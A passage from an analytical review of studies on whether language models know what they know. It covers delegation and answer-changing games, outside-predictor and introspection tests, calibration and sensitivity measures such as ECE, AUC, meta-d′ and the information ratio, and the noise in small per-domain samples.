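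### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of format, $F$, is the average difference between the columns. The main effect of knowledge type, $K$, is the average difference between the rows:

$$F = \frac{(a-b)+(c-d)}{2}, \qquad K = \frac{(a-c)+(b-d)}{2}$$

An interaction means that the effect of one variable depends on the other. Its size, $I$, is a difference of differences, here the effect of format on reasoning questions minus its effect on factual ones:

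$$I = (a-b)-(c-d)$$

The original comparison between GPQA and SimpleQA measures $a-d$, which equals $F+K$, so it cannot separate $F$ from $K$. It also contains no information about $I$. The invented lifts below, in percentage points, show three very different patterns that would all have produced the original result.

| Where the models have insight | GPQA | GPSA | SimpleMC | SimpleQA | $F$ | $K$ | $I$ |
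|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever they can see options | 20 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Whenever they have to reason | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Only when reasoning about options they can see | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

In the last row, options add 16 points on reasoning questions and nothing on factual ones. The main effects alone would be misleading because they show only the average gain of 8 points.

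### What the completed comparison showed

The real accuracy-lift results looked most like the first row. Several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded on SimpleMC, and most did much worse on GPSA than on GPQA. However, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* shows that format can change the lift without changing a model's self-knowledge.

The lift, meaning the gain in accuracy on the questions a model keeps, depends on how readily the model delegates. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, and its 70 errors include the 60 questions it is least sure of. If it delegates only the 10 it is least sure of, its accuracy on the rest is 30 out of 90, a lift of 3 points. If it delegates all 60, its accuracy on the rest is 30 out of 40, a lift of 45 points, even though its sense of which questions are hard hasn't changed.

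The lift also falls when a model changes a right answer between the baseline test and the game. In the final set of experiments, models changed nearly 30% of the answers they chose to give. An uncertain model that guesses again has at least a 25% chance of being right on a four-option question, but almost no chance on a short factual question.

These two problems account for most of the failures on SimpleQA. GPT-4o delegated too few questions, while Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3 delegated too many. DeepSeek's model changed too many right answers to wrong ones. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same and also delegated too many questions.

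The second report therefore switched to the correlation between a model's choice to answer and whether its baseline answer was right. On this measure the four sets looked much more alike, most models did better than chance on all of them, and the highest correlation was 0.32. The correlation still depends on how readily the model delegates, although the report says that only a model's ability to use its internal confidence can now affect the score. For the model in the example above, the correlation would be 0.22 if it handed over ten questions and 0.80 if it handed over sixty.

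The final study, with all 17 models, also adjusted for surface signs of difficulty. It found no significant difference between reasoning and factual questions (p = 0.32) or between multiple choice and short answer (p = 0.08), so the large gap in the original comparison probably did not reflect a difference in self-knowledge. But a p-value of 0.08 is weak evidence that format makes no difference, and neither test measures the interaction between format and kind of knowledge, which takes a much larger sample to detect. Individual models also varied widely between question sets. In the second report, Grok 3, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model showed significant self-knowledge on all four sets.

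Crossing the variables still leaves other differences between the formats. The models averaged 48% on the multiple-choice sets, partly through lucky guesses, and about 23% on the short-answer sets. If they knew 31% of the multiple-choice answers and guessed the rest at random among four options, they would score 48%, and over a third of their right answers would be guesses. A model that knew exactly which answers it was guessing would then have a correlation of about 0.69 on multiple choice, compared with 1 on short answers. The correlations in the two formats could therefore be equal even if the models had better self-knowledge in multiple choice.

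The short-answer sets are also at a disadvantage because Ackerman excluded questions that the models declined to answer, usually by saying that they didn't know. Excluding them is reasonable, since there is no answer to mark, but it removes the questions on which the models most openly recognised their ignorance.

### Surface signs of difficulty

A model could delegate sensibly without any self-knowledge by handing over questions that look hard. It could also rely on its past results. When the prompts in *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* included feedback on each model's 50 earlier answers, accuracy lift on SimpleQA rose sharply, and the models repeatedly cited that feedback when explaining their choices.

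Ackerman adjusted for surface cues with partial correlation, the method Lin and colleagues used to compare answering with judging. The analysis controlled for question length and the share of non-letter characters in every set, for domain and human-rated difficulty in the science questions, and for topic and answer type in the factual questions. Models that reveal their output probabilities also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would know each answer.

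The models relied on such cues even when the cues were misleading. Sonnet 3.5 tended to delegate questions whose answer was a person, although it did about as well on those as on the rest. Across all models and sets, nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy, so in those cases the models were delegating the kinds of questions they were better at.

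With these controls, the correlation between delegating and being wrong at baseline reached at most 0.3. A model can be certain and still wrong, so errors are only a rough guide to the uncertainty it could have detected. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the baseline answer, which measures how undecided the model was. The best model's correlation between entropy and delegation was nearly 0.5, and most of the models with available probabilities had significant correlations on both multiple-choice sets. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation that remains after the controls. Reasoning and factual questions again did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Ackerman calculated entropy only for multiple choice, so the entropy results can't be compared across formats.

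Controlling for a model's estimate of how many people know an answer may remove some real self-knowledge, because the model may base that estimate partly on its own uncertainty.

The controls may also remove too little of the confounding. For example, none of them measures how rarely the people or places in a question appear in the training text, and a model could treat an unfamiliar name as a sign that it should delegate. If a missed cue were the only link between entropy and delegation, the correlation between them would be the product of the cue's correlations with each. A cue that correlates at 0.7 with both could produce a correlation of 0.49, and one that correlates at 0.55 with both could produce 0.30. A single missed cue would have to be very strong to explain the best result, but several weaker ones together might be enough.

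Ackerman considers two other explanations. Companies may have trained their models to identify the kinds of question they are bad at, but this would be less likely to help with obscure facts, on which the models did just as well. Alternatively, the possible answers and the option to delegate may compete for probability, so a model delegates automatically when it has no clearly preferred answer. To test this, Ackerman had some of the models choose whether to delegate before they could give an answer. The correlations were smaller but generally remained.

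The game seems to improve on asking for a confidence rating. In most comparisons, stated confidence followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than the choices in the game did.

### The Second Chance Game

Knowing whether one can answer a question is different from knowing what one's answer would be. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the prompt repeats a baseline question with a statement, which may or may not be true, that the model's earlier answer was wrong, and an instruction to give a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

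Models also change answers simply because the wording of a prompt changes. A control prompt therefore says that the earlier response was lost and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes a share $c$ of its answers in the game and $c_0$ in the control, its score is

$$\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

A model that changed 50% of its answers in the game and 20% in the control would score 0.375, and one that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1. Newer and larger models tended to do better, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Scores did not differ significantly by knowledge type (p = 0.09) or format (p = 0.26).

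A model might also change its answers by guessing, by picking an implausible option or by making its choices more random. Ackerman checked for these three strategies in twelve model set-ups on the multiple-choice sets. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets that none of the strategies could explain. For instance, when these models changed an answer, they picked their second choice from baseline more often than chance would predict.

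These checks can't rule out the further possibility that a model told to choose again avoids the option most people would pick. That option is often the model's own first choice, so the model would tend to end up with its second choice. The informative questions are those where the model's baseline answer was unusual. If it avoids that answer rather than the popular one, it probably knows something about itself.

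### Comparison with an outside predictor

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to see whether a second model can predict the first model's behaviour as well as the first model can. If it can, the first model's predictions about itself need not involve any special knowledge. This may not matter to a user who only wants to know which answers to check, but it matters for any claim that a model can introspect.

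*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* includes a small test of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same 50 questions, answers and feedback as Sonnet 3.5, then guessed whether Sonnet would get each new question right. These guesses significantly predicted which questions Sonnet delegated, although Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal activity. But Sonnet's baseline correctness still predicted delegation after adjusting for Gemini's guesses and the other controls (p < 0.001), which is some evidence of self-knowledge.

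*Looking Inward* gives the outside predictor far more data. The researchers trained models on about 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, such as whether they would give an even number or what the second letter of their answer would be. They then trained other models on the same examples and tested all of them on new kinds of prompt, without letting them write out any reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions.

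| Predictor | Predicting GPT-4o | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.6% | 48.5% |

The interaction between predictor and target measures self-knowledge here. A better predictor would do well in both columns, and an easily predicted model would have high scores in both rows, but neither effect would make each model the best predictor of itself. The difference of differences is $(49.4-36.6)-(31.8-48.5)=29.5$ points, or an average self-advantage of about 15 points per model. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

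In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The advantage did not extend to every behaviour. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user questioned it, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The baseline was 50%, so without the comparison to GPT-4o, Llama's score could have looked like evidence of self-knowledge. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general.

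### Similarity between models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best because no other model resembles it as closely. A model that bases every prediction on how it would respond itself will be most accurate about itself and fairly accurate about closely related models, without having any knowledge specifically about itself.

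To control for this, Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including copies of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities the model assigned to the sentences. The prompted measure came from the model's answers to questions such as which sentence is better English. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its prompted answers should match those probabilities more closely than they match a nearly identical model's.

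On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between prompted answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's prompted answers did not match its own probabilities significantly better than they matched those of a copy with a different random start or of another model from the same family. For unrelated models, the correlation was 0.03 lower. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which the models chose the better next word for a text.

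These results show that similarity can produce a self-advantage, but they are weaker evidence that similarity caused the advantage in *Looking Inward*, because the two studies differ in three important ways.

- Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. In *Looking Inward*, models were also poor at this before training.
- The prompts they quote ask about English, not about the model. A model could correctly report that a sentence is ungrammatical even if it assigns the sentence a high probability, and the larger models did in fact choose the grammatical sentence more often when prompted than their probabilities would suggest.
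- A model that can look inward would also predict a near-identical copy well, just as a person's insight into themselves might help them predict an identical twin. The closer the comparison model is, the less room there is for a self-advantage to appear.

Song and colleagues' regression has a related problem. Each model has a similarity of exactly 1 with itself and with no other model, so the regression estimates the self-advantage as a departure from a straight line fitted mostly to less similar pairs. Models matched themselves slightly less well than the line predicted, but this could be because the true relation is curved. The near-copies provide a more direct comparison, though they all belong to one family, OLMo.

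The objection still applies to *Looking Inward*, which never compared a model with a near-copy of itself. GPT-4o and Llama differ enough that each model's greater similarity to itself could explain part of the 15-point advantage. Training the outside predictor on the other model's behaviour should reduce this effect, but some of the predictor's original behaviour may persist. Song and colleagues accept that larger or closed models might show introspection in other settings.

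In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) found that stated confidence showed no significant self-knowledge specific to the individual model in any domain they tested. Mathematics at first appeared to be an exception because models that reason before replying worked on the problem when asked how confident they were, so their confidence reflected an attempt at the answer. A researcher who compared domains without noticing this would conclude that models know themselves better in mathematics than elsewhere.

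### Self-reports that the input can explain

An outside predictor can be a simple classifier instead of another language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applied such classifiers to earlier studies that claimed models could report on their own internal activity. The classifiers received only the input text in numerical form, before the model had processed it.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did better than chance, but Singh and colleagues' classifiers did as well or better when the labels came from the main patterns in the model's activity, so a model could have succeeded from the text alone.

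Labels based on a probe trained to detect unethical actions had a different control. The probe was trained on shuffled ethical labels, so its output no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

Results were similar in a 2026 study in which models used one of three labels to report whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt influenced them more. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, and a classifier that saw only two names from the prompt was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%.

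Singh and colleagues also found complete aliasing in an experiment by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. Lindsey had reported that Claude models could sometimes detect an artificial signal added to their internal activity. The experiment had only normal and altered trials, so "my activity has been altered" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any direct alteration. Four open models often reported an alteration on these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the original Claude models this way.

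These controls show that a model can pass the tests without introspection, but don't rule out that the models have it. Even if a classifier succeeds using only the input, the model may have used different information. The shuffled labels may also have defined a pattern in the model's activity that is unusually hard to learn from a few examples.

Singh and colleagues are more favourable to *Looking Inward*. They accept that its results are consistent with a model having access to information that an outsider lacks, but note that the model could be simulating its own response to the prompt and reporting the result. That wouldn't require it to represent its own states as such, which is their stricter condition for introspection. The looser condition, access to information that an outsider lacks, is enough for self-judgment as defined here, because a model that correctly anticipates its own errors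 is useful however it does so.

The Delegate Game has not yet been tested against an equally strong outside predictor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had only 50 examples of Sonnet 3.5's performance. A stricter test would train a second model, or a classifier that sees only the question, on thousands of the first model's baseline results in all four sets. If the first model's choices still predicted its errors after adjusting for the outside predictor's predictions, surface cues would be a much less likely explanation.

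## Comparing confidence between models of different accuracy

Scores in the Delegate Game depended partly on how often a model delegated and how many questions it could answer. Measures of confidence have a similar weakness, because a model that answers more accurately, or works in an easier domain, can look better at judging its own certainty even if it uses its evidence no better.

### Calibration and sensitivity

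Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of right answers, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It is sensitive if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have one property without the other. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model has 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. A user could pick out all the errors, although the model is extremely overconfident about them.

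Developers can often repair a model's calibration by rescaling its confidence scores. Rescaling normally keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't improve sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

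$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0 in a domain where it is right 95% of the time and 0.45 in a domain where it is right half the time. Its self-judgment is equally uninformative in both domains because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

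Many current models come close to this behaviour. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the three numbers each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in only 79% of those.

ECE can miss errors within a bin. If half the answers in a bin are overconfident by ten points and half are underconfident by ten, the bin adds nothing to ECE. Small samples, by contrast, push ECE up.

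Suppose a model's confidence varies only slightly around 80%, and 80% of its answers are right. Its true calibration error is zero. If researchers sort 100 of its answers into ten bins of ten, some bins will contain seven right answers and others nine. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. For accuracy $p$ and $n$ answers per bin, the average gap is about

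$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

This gives an ECE of about 0.10 with 10 answers per bin and 0.03 with 100. A domain with 100 items would therefore appear to have three times the calibration error of a domain with 1,000. The bias is also smaller for more accurate models. With 10 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.12 if it is right half the time and 0.06 if it is right 95% of the time.

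Using fewer bins reduces the noise but hides more real errors. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that minimises the bias grows with the sample size. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction to the confidence from one set of answers and measures how much the correction helps on another. Noise in the learned correction can only lower the estimate.

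### The area under the curve

The usual measure of sensitivity is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 70% and two wrong ones have 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

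A less accurate assistant can be more useful than a more accurate one if it has a higher AUC. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derived a formula for the accuracy of a person who follows either their own judgment or the assistant's, whichever is more likely to be right. Under this formula, a person who is right 70% of the time reaches about 84% with an assistant that has an accuracy of 70% and an AUC of 0.92, but about 81% with one that has an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.64. The calculation assumes that the person knows how far to trust each level of confidence.

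Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on the share of right answers, as long as the confidence of right answers and of wrong answers stays the same. But it does depend on how hard the task is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, shows why for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The standard model makes four assumptions:

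- Each item gives the model a single amount of evidence, which can point either way.
- Across items, the evidence from positive and from negative sentences follows two normal distributions with the same spread.
- The model answers "positive" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold.
- Confidence comes from the same evidence and grows with its distance from the threshold.

The distance between the two distributions, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"). It measures how well the model can do the task:

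$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences it calls positive. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Rates of 84% and 16% give a $d'$ of about $1-(-1)=2$.

If the threshold lies midway between the distributions and the model uses all of its evidence when it states its confidence, then

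$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}) - p^2}{2p(1-p)}, \qquad p = \Phi(d'/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$ and $p$ is the model's accuracy.

| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three models in the table assign confidence as well as their evidence allows, so the third model's having the highest AUC does not show that it has better self-judgment.

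### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that a model using all its evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio, which is meant to measure how much of the available evidence reaches the confidence ratings. For example, if a model has a $d'$ of 2 but its confidence is only as informative as that of the first model in the table, its meta-$d'$ is 1 and its M-ratio is 0.5.

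In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 such measures on data from people doing two-choice visual tasks. The numbers in brackets show how many standard deviations a measure changed when the task became easier or when Rahnev recoded the ratings to be more confident. He did not test ECE, so the ECE row is based on its formula.

| Measure | Share of right answers | Easier task | Tendency to sound sure |
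|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Matters unless confidence changes with it | Matters for the same reason | Matters directly |
| AUC | No direct effect | Large rise (+2.29) | Moderate rise (+0.51) |
| Meta-$d'$ | No direct effect | Large rise (+2.47) | Moderate rise (+0.44) |
| M-ratio | No direct effect | Small fall (−0.18) | Small rise (+0.27) |

A model's tendency to sound sure doesn't affect AUC if the ratings stay in the same order. On a scale with only a few levels, however, it makes some ratings equal, which can change AUC.

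Servajean and Servajean applied the M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" was missing. They gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer, in at least 10,000 trials per task. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model left some of its evidence unused when rating its confidence.

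Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with $d'$, so it largely reflected how well the models did the tasks. For both GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model, AUC differed significantly between tasks but M-ratio did not. In one comparison, DeepSeek's model had a higher AUC but a lower M-ratio on positive and negative sentences than Mistral's model had on speech and writing.

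### Objections to meta-d′ for language models

Most questions put to language models don't have just two possible answers. Cacioli argues that meta-$d'$ has no meaning for open questions because they offer no two-way choice from which to calculate $d'$. Researchers can force a fit by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item, but then both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio, the M-ratio, stays near 1 regardless of the model's behavior, and departs from it mainly when confidence has a different spread for right answers than for wrong ones. The first version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio in this way, and the resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratio of the two spreads.

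The objection applies to Dai and Wang, whose printed formulas for $d'$ and meta-$d'$ differ only in the threshold between high and low confidence. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems and reported M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Dividing each model's meta-$d'$ by its M-ratio gives its $d'$, which lies between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six, although their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. Dividing by $d'$ therefore made almost no adjustment for accuracy, and the M-ratios largely repeat the ranking by meta-$d'$.

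Servajean and Servajean accept that the assumptions may fail outside two-choice tasks and recommend meta-$d'$ only where it fits. The assumptions may also fail on their own tasks. According to the theory, a warning that one kind of error has serious consequences should move the threshold and leave $d'$ unchanged. Such warnings did move the threshold, but on the missing-word task they also changed GPT-5's $d'$ by up to 41%.

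Test sets for language models also usually mix easy and hard questions, and Rahnev notes that calculating one score across difficulty levels can inflate it. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) interprets M-ratios above 1 as confidence carrying more information than expected, but mixed difficulty could produce them too. The ratio is also unstable when $d'$ is below about 1, because $d'$ is the divisor.

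### Four models and a corrected scorer

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli used a measure that needs no two-way choice:

$$\text{information ratio} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

$H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A ratio $I/H$ of 0.3 means the confidence removes 30% of it. Confidence here is the average log probability the model assigned to the tokens in its answer, sorted into eight bins.

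Four small open models answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. The table gives results at a temperature of 1, and the first two columns of figures show how the results changed when Cacioli corrected the scoring program.

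| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information ratio, TriviaQA | AUC, TriviaQA (corrected) | Information ratio, Natural Questions (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.760 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.157 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.847 | 0.145 |

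Before the correction, the ranking by information ratio was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, so the earlier version concluded that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli's later paper, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), still cites these "fully inverted rankings", which Cacioli has since withdrawn.

The old scorer often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) explains how this can distort a measure of confidence. If confidence and the scorer's mistakes both depend on answer length, confidence will look more informative partly because it predicts those mistakes. The information ratio for Mistral, the wordiest model, fell by more than a third once the scorer accepted any answer that contained a listed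 solution.

On the corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and the information ratio is −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. With only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.80, in either direction, a third of the time. Cacioli also says that Gemma 2 has the least informative confidence on both datasets, but in the published table Mistral scores lower on Natural Questions. The corrected order is provisional, because 18.4% of the answers the new scorer still rejects are right, and this share differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

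AUC and the information ratio ranked the four models in the same order on both sets, so allowing for accuracy did not change the ranking. The ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of the base rate. If a model is highly confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, its AUC is 0.75 at any base rate, but its information ratio is 0.19 when half its answers are right and 0.16 when 90% are. The ratio also doesn't adjust for difficulty, because it compares confidence with all the information about correctness, not with the evidence the model had.

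Varying the temperature allows a comparison within each model. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, accuracy fell, but the information ratio varied by less than 0.03 for three of the four models. This suggests that accuracy alone doesn't determine the ratio, though the added errors came from random word choice rather than hard questions.

Cacioli found that the information ratio ranked the models in the same order as the gain in accuracy from keeping only the more confident half of their answers. The gain was 26.3 points for Llama Base, 24.4 for Llama Instruct and 17.4 for Gemma 2. But a more accurate model has less room to improve. As a share of the largest possible gain, the increases are 55%, 59% and 47%, which puts Llama Instruct ahead of Llama Base.

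Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, also report that the most accurate model isn't the best at judging itself. They call their measure calibration, but it is an AUC that isn't adjusted for accuracy. With P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 56% and an AUC of 0.62 on MMLU. The much smaller Ministral-3-3B had an accuracy of 35% and an AUC of 0.67. That difference in AUC is about two standard errors, and it was only 0.01 on medical exam questions. GPT-4.1's mistakes may also have been harder to spot.

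### Subtracting a permutation baseline

The information ratio has a small-sample bias like that of ECE. Even if confidence is unrelated to correctness, some bins will contain more right answers than others by chance, and the formula counts this as information. Cacioli therefore shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times to remove any real relation, and calculated the information each time. Cacioli then subtracted the average of these results, called the permutation baseline, from the original figure.

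With eight bins, the baseline is roughly $5/N$ bits for $N$ answers. That is 0.001 bits for the 5,000 trivia questions, but about 0.05 bits for a domain with 100 questions, which is a third of Gemma 2's score.

Shuffling doesn't work for ECE, because an ECE of zero means perfect calibration, not the absence of a relation between confidence and correctness. The equivalent baseline keeps each stated confidence and marks the answer right at random with that probability. The average ECE over many such simulations is the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model.

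Subtracting this baseline can remove too much. Suppose a model is 60% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, a true error of 0.20. With ten answers per bin, the measured ECE averages 0.21 and the baseline 0.12, so subtraction leaves only 0.09. Sampling noise adds little to the measured error when the true error is large. The baseline is therefore more useful for checking whether an error exceeds noise than for correcting it exactly.

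### Differences between domains

Cacioli split TriviaQA into six domains. Science and technology had the lowest information ratio for all four models.

| Domain | Llama Instruct | Mistral | Llama Base | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
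| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four answered the same 634 science questions. Peculiarities of those questions would lower every model's score. For Gemma 2, the science score is only 0.005 below the geography score.

The results also can't show that models have less insight into science. The measure doesn't adjust for difficulty, so the same pattern could come from harder questions or from a scorer that rejects more right answers in science than in other domains. In the earlier version, arts and literature was the strongest domain for every model, but this stopped being true once Cacioli included pop culture and sports.

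### Holding the strength of the evidence fixed

A more direct way to deal with difficulty is to set it in advance. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short patient descriptions pointing to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression. The evidence was strong, moderate or evenly balanced, and the information was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Using three versions of the prompt for each description gave 135 trials, of which 108 had a right answer.

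GPT-4.1 nano got 93.5% of its 108 diagnoses right, with an AUC of 0.876. Nazzal used a regression to control for the strength of the evidence, the quality of the information and the prompt, and found that the model's confidence was 5.15 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, with a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8.

These results all depend on seven wrong answers. Each accounts for a seventh of the AUC, so moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUC by 0.14. The errors occurred in only two of the twelve kinds of case with a right answer, both with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type decline. The regression treats moderate evidence for either diagnosis as equally difficult, but the model made no errors when such evidence pointed to depression. Some of the 5.15 points could therefore reflect differences in difficulty that the regression didn't adjust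 for.

The cleanest comparison is among cases with moderate, conflicting evidence, which produced five of the errors. In these cases, the model's confidence averaged 76% when it was right and 70% when it was wrong. This difference agrees with the regression but comes from nine answers to three descriptions.

Nazzal also reports, as an exploratory result, an M-ratio (meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$) of 0.31, which would mean that confidence reflected less than a third of the available evidence. The model never mistook depression for Alzheimer-type decline, so its false-alarm rate was zero and its $d'$ would have been infinite. A standard correction replaced the zero with 0.009, and the resulting $d'$ of 3.46 depends heavily on the choice of correction. The meta-$d'$ of 1.07 is also hard to reconcile with the AUC, since a model with a $d'$ of 1.07 and no bias towards either diagnosis would have an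 AUC of only about 0.67.

Four other GPT models took the same test. GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.919 with six errors, and GPT-4.1 mini had 0.786 with four. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUC could not be calculated, although its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence.

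## Rates for single domains from few items

GPT-4.1 nano's AUC in Nazzal's medical test depended on seven wrong answers. Researchers who break a larger test down by domain often compare many groups that small.

### How far apart chance puts identical domains

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 80% of the time in each of 20 domains, and researchers test it on 20 items per domain. The standard error of each domain's rate is 8.9 points. The highest and lowest of 20 such rates typically lie about 3.7 standard errors apart. The best domain would therefore score about 95% and the worst about 62%, a gap of 33 points even though the judge is equally accurate in both. With 200 items per domain, the gap would still be about 11 points.

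In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied whether 18 models can correctly judge their own accuracy in different subjects. In one part, eight of the models answered 15 questions in each of ten MMLU Pro categories. GPT-5.5 scored between 80% and 100%, a range of 20 points, but a model with the same accuracy in every category would typically show a range of about 26. GPT-5.4's scores ran from 40% in mathematics and physics to 80% in economics and psychology. A model with a true rate of 60% in every category would show a range at least that wide about one time in six, so these scores are only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is better at some subjects than others.

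GPT-5.4-mini scored 20% in both chemistry and business, and 73% in economics, health and psychology. If its true rate were the same in every category, differences this large would appear less than 1% of the time, so at least some of the categories differ. Fifteen items per category are enough to detect large differences, but too few to rank the categories in between reliably.

### Small domains at both ends of the ranking

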